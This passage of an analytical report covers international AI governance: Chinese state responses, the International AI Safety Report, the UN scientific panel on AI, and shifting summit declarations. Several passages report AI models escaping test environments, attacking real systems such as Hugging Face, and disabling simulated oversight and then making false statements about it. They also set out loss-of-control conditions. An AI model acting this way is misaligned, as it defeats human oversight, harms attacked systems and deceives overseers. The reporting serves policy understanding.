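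Much like Trump, Chinese state media suspected American company leaders of having a hidden motive, but because of their nationality rather than their party. The policy the leaders proposed probably mattered too, because a slowdown agreed among American companies would have left China out of the negotiations.

The *Qiushi* essay also came out at a diplomatically convenient time, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

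But diplomacy can't explain everything. The first framework predates these talks by two years, and a compulsory standard for agents would impose costs on Chinese companies. Officials also have their own reasons to worry. In August, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got past the barriers of a British AI Security Institute test. On September 1, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, urged vigilance over models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

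No representative survey appears to have measured whether Chinese citizens trust their country's AI experts. In July 2026 the state broadcaster CGTN reported a global online poll in which 85.4% of respondents thought that rapid AI development was creating new challenges for security and governance, according to Dainik Hawk's *सीजीटीएन सर्वे*, an Indian news report. In the same poll, 82.6% wanted developing countries to have more say over AI rules, which is also Beijing's position. The respondents were not a sample of the Chinese public, and people who answer a broadcaster's online poll are unlikely to represent any other population. Tse's statement that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently is the judgement of one well-placed observer.

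Chinese companies' plans may soon test how much the warnings count when they conflict with growth. Zhipu, a leading AI developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. Framework 3.0 describes the same process as a reason for vigilance. If regulators restrained such a project even though it set back a national champion, that would be much stronger evidence that the government had adopted the warnings than another warning in an official document.

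## International scientific panels that avoid recommending policy

President Trump and Chinese state media both answered the AI companies' warnings of September 2026 by questioning the motives behind them. An assessment by experts from many countries, including the United States and China, should be harder to dismiss that way. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley, was the first attempt at such an assessment. In 2025 the United Nations created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Governments help choose the experts for both, but the experts control the text. They state where they disagree and do not recommend policies.

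The ban on recommendations is meant to help rival governments accept the same findings. A ministry can agree that AI agents sometimes break their safety instructions without committing to license the companies that build them. Myrick's experiment gives this approach some support. A non-partisan source brought Americans closer to agreement on how serious the threat from China was, though not on what to do about it.

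### Who approves the wording

SpaceDaily says the UN panel aims to be for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is for global warming. The IPCC also avoids recommending policy, but governments have much more control over what it publishes. Scientists draft a summary for policymakers, and government delegates go through it line by line until nobody objects. The scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the full report.

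| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' part in choosing experts | They nominate advisers, but not the writers | The General Assembly appoints 40 people whom the Secretary-General recommends | They nominate authors, and a bureau they elect makes the selection |
| Who decides the wording | The writers | The panel's members | Scientists draft the summary and governments approve each line |
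| What an unhappy government can do | Withdraw its support | Criticise the findings or oppose renewing the panel | Hold up the summary until the wording changes |

Line-by-line approval gives governments a stake in the result, because a delegation that has agreed to a sentence can't easily call it foreign propaganda afterwards. But it usually makes the wording vaguer. If 195 governments review a sentence and each independently has a 1% chance of objecting, the probability that none objects is 0.99¹⁹⁵, or about 14%. In practice, delegates negotiate, so most sentences are kept, though often in a weaker form. In Berlin in 2014, delegates reviewing an IPCC summary cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, leaving them only in the longer documents behind the summary.

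A government that approves a scientific panel's findings isn't obliged to stand by them later. In December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" an IPCC report, even though IPCC governments had approved its summary two months earlier.

The process is also slow. An IPCC assessment takes more than five years, and AI can change a great deal in a few weeks. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) was completed on December 5, 2024. Before it came out the next month, OpenAI announced o3, a model that did far better than earlier models on several of the hardest tests. Bengio had to add a note acknowledging that o3 had made a breakthrough he had until recently thought out of reach on a test of abstract reasoning. A round of diplomatic approval would have made the report even more out of date.

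In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, calls the balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility fragile. He warns that institutions that lose this balance "lose authority and wither". The AI panels have given more weight to credibility than to legitimacy, which makes it easy for a government to withdraw.

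### The International AI Safety Report loses a country

The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a shared scientific report, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. An interim version came out in May 2024 for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, by 96 experts, followed in January 2025. The second, by more than 100, came out in February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works.

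About 30 countries each nominated someone to the report's advisory panel. People often describe this as those countries backing the report, which can mislead. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), states that the panel gave only technical feedback and that the text does not necessarily represent any government's views. Nominating an adviser therefore commits a government to less than endorsing the report would, but it makes it likely that someone close to the government read a draft, since many of the 2025 nominees worked for ministries or public agencies.

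The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report lists an adviser from the US Department of Commerce, Saif M. Khan. The 2026 edition does not list the United States. Both editions list the same 29 other countries and three organisations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries). An October 2025 update still gave the number of countries as 30 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*), so the United States probably dropped out in the four months after that.

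Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department did not explain the decision when a journalist asked, so the reason has to be inferred. The change of administration is the obvious explanation, since Joe Biden was still president when the experts finished writing the first edition. An objection to the content seems less likely. The second edition dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which should have made it easier for the administration to stay if those subjects had been the obstacle. Republicans had objected to at least bias as an AI safety topic. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope to concentrate on the most uncertain risks and leave wider ones to bodies such as the UN panel.

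A general US retreat from international bodies fits better as an explanation. In January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization and announced that it would also leave the IPCC, even though it had a say over every line of the IPCC's summaries.

### Writing about a risk that experts dispute

The 2026 edition divides loss of control into three conditions: AI systems would need abilities that could defeat human oversight, a tendency to use those abilities harmfully, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. The writers can then describe the evidence on each condition without agreeing on the overall danger. They report, for example, that models in laboratory tests disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. They also judge that AI agents cannot yet work alone for long enough to escape human control.

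The panel reports that experts disagree about the danger of losing control of AI. Some find even human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. The panel concludes that loss of control is "a risk with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".

Wording like this lets people who disagree work on the same document. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the extinction statement, and Arvind Narayanan, who doubts many predictions of catastrophe, advised on both editions. Deborah Raji, who had told Politico that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers, helped write the first edition.

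When a panel reports only that "experts disagree", a minister can quote whichever side suits the government's existing policy, and readers can't tell how many experts are on each side. The IPCC defines some of its terms numerically, so "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The 2026 International AI Safety Report includes forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but it gives no probability for loss of control, and the evidence may be too thin to support one.

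The International AI Safety Report also doesn't recommend a policy when it discusses what governments might do. It says that keeping AI out of critical systems such as power grids would sacrifice some of its benefits, and that allowing it in could be dangerous if the safeguards fail. It calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to harm.

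Ministers supplied the political framing in their forewords. In 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, wrote about trust, adoption and growth, and mentioned the AI Security Institute. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, introduced the same findings by tying AI safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power. Ministers can easily frame a text without recommendations in different ways, which may be one reason why governments with such different priorities keep supporting the project.

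### The UN panel and the American vote

The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for the UN panel. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel must produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report each year, and it may not deal with military uses of AI. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

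The idea for the panel came from an earlier UN advisory body that recommended policies. In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres told the panel's new members that their predecessors' work had been policy-oriented and that theirs was scientific.

The UN General Assembly adopted these rules without a vote on August 26, 2025, seven months into Trump's second term. American diplomats could have demanded a vote. At the same meeting, they did so on a resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

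They did demand a vote on February 12, 2026, when the Assembly appointed the 40 members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 countries in favour and two against, the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

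This time the United States gave reasons for its opposition. Its representative, who spoke "with sovereignty in mind", called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Inquirer reports that she also objected to how the UN had selected the panel's members and to the influence of authoritarian governments.

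The United States objected to the UN having any role in AI, and a promise to make no recommendations does not address that objection. The panel's findings can't have been the problem, because it had not yet met. It also has no power to regulate anything. Two of its 40 members are American, but they do not represent their government.

Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, whom it linked to a state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour and asked the panel's members to publish how they would handle evidence and differences of opinion. China asked them to give priority to helping countries build their own AI capacity.

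### What the UN panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its first report in three months. The panel describes a "broad consensus" among its members and says that none of them has to endorse every point. It devotes a section to questions it can't yet answer with confidence, including how much AI helps people without state backing make biological weapons. The panel is more definite about control. It says science offers no guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and there are already cases where they have not.

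Much of the report is about inequality between countries. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China has 15%. The panel also treats safety as a particular problem for poorer countries. For example, models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little online text. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides".

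The panel does not always avoid giving advice. It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, scientists and AI companies, which comes close to recommending a larger role for the UN, its parent organisation. That is exactly what the United States had objected to. People associated with the panel went further. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "Do not wait", according to the United Nations (2026). In the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Ressa described the risks to "our species" as too high. Politicians who hear only these statements could reasonably conclude that the panel favours regulation.

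Critics also attack the UN panel from the other direction. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is always political. In his view, the panel warns about the power of a few companies while promoting a spread of AI that would depend on those same companies. He and the American diplomats disagree about the direction of the panel's bias, but both reject the idea that a scientific mandate keeps politics out of its work.

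The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report are not fully independent of each other, so when they agree, a government is hearing partly from the same people. Bengio and at least four other panel members worked on the report's 2025 edition. The panel also cites the 2026 edition for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the second publication of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, deals with the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test in July 2026 and their attack on Hugging Face. It uses nearly the same three conditions for loss of control as the International AI Safety Report. Bengio said that all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as evidence that AI would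 remain controllable.

The definition of loss of control affects how alarming the incident looks. The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The UN panel's brief also covers situations in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. An attack that people eventually halted doesn't meet the first definition but comes much closer to meeting the second. Officials can therefore find a scientific definition that helps them whether they want to play the incident down or play it up.

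The panel released its brief on September 21, a week after Trump called AI doom a hoax, while world leaders were gathering in New York. Trump rejected international control of AI in his speech there.

### From safety to impact

The AI summits that began at Bletchley have changed their official theme, and which countries are willing to sign their declarations has also changed.

| Summit | Theme in its title | Who signed the main declaration | United States | Britain | China |
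|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Safety | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | None | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Action | About 60 countries | No | No | Yes |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Impact | About 90 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Delhi total varies because countries kept joining. The Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two organisations. A few days later, the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) counted 89 countries and the EU.

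The shift in focus to development may have brought in governments that would have had little interest in a summit about extinction. The UN panel quotes an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. The group that speaks for developing countries at the UN has consistently asked for inclusion and help building capacity. Three times as many governments signed in Delhi as at Bletchley, and any future agreement on AI risk will need many of them.

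The new theme can also be read as pushing the risks aside. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. The Bletchley declaration acknowledged a potential for catastrophic harm, while the Delhi declaration presents secure and trustworthy AI mainly as a way to build trust and increase economic and social benefits. One of the Delhi declaration's seven themes covers both trustworthiness and energy efficiency, and the declaration contains no concrete commitments. Fortune reports that leading AI companies made two voluntary safety commitments at the summit.

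The number of signatures doesn't settle the matter, because a weaker text is easier to sign. The American signature is especially hard to interpret. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance complained of hand-wringing about safety, and the United States refused to sign a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the text didn't address national security enough. A year later, the United States signed in Delhi, nine days after voting against the UN panel.

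The framing may have helped. According to NewsX, the Delhi declaration strongly emphasises national sovereignty, the value the American diplomat had invoked against the panel. But signing also required no concessions, and the United States wanted better relations with India, which joined an American-led alliance on computer chips during the summit.

The second reading is more convincing for the declarations themselves but less so for the scientific reports. The UN panel had a broad mandate, members from every region and a strong interest in development, and it still warned of catastrophic outcomes. Its example of unsafe answers in less common languages shows that an expert can describe a safety problem as a development problem without making it sound less serious. Leaders' declarations have become milder while scientists' findings have become more worrying, so a government can now endorse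 the declarations and ignore the findings.

### Citations in laws and official guidance

The clearest link between either body and binding law is California's SB 53. The report by Governor Newsom's expert group relied on the International AI Safety Report for its account of AI's dangers. SB 53 cites the Californian experts but not the international ones, so a count of direct citations would miss the connection. Rishi Bommasani helped write both reports, so it is hard to separate the international report's influence from that of the people who worked on it.

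This happened in the United States, whose federal government withdrew its support a few months later. A state legislature can use a scientific report without federal approval, and no provision of SB 53 depends on whether the United States nominates an adviser.

Other evidence that the report influenced governments is weaker. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) presents the report on a government website and names the country's adviser, but doesn't say how Australia will respond to the findings. The EU's code of practice covers many of the same dangers, but Bengio helped write that too, so the overlap may not be due to the report. Andy Burnham relied on Britain's own AI Security Institute when he warned of a tipping point.

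The UN panel has had little time to influence any law. Governments discussed its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. The panel will present its first full report at the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and the Dialogue's co-chairs are supposed to seek agreement among governments on priorities. The General Assembly can then reconsider the panel's mandate in the session that begins in September 2027, and the United States, which has already voted against it, could do so again.
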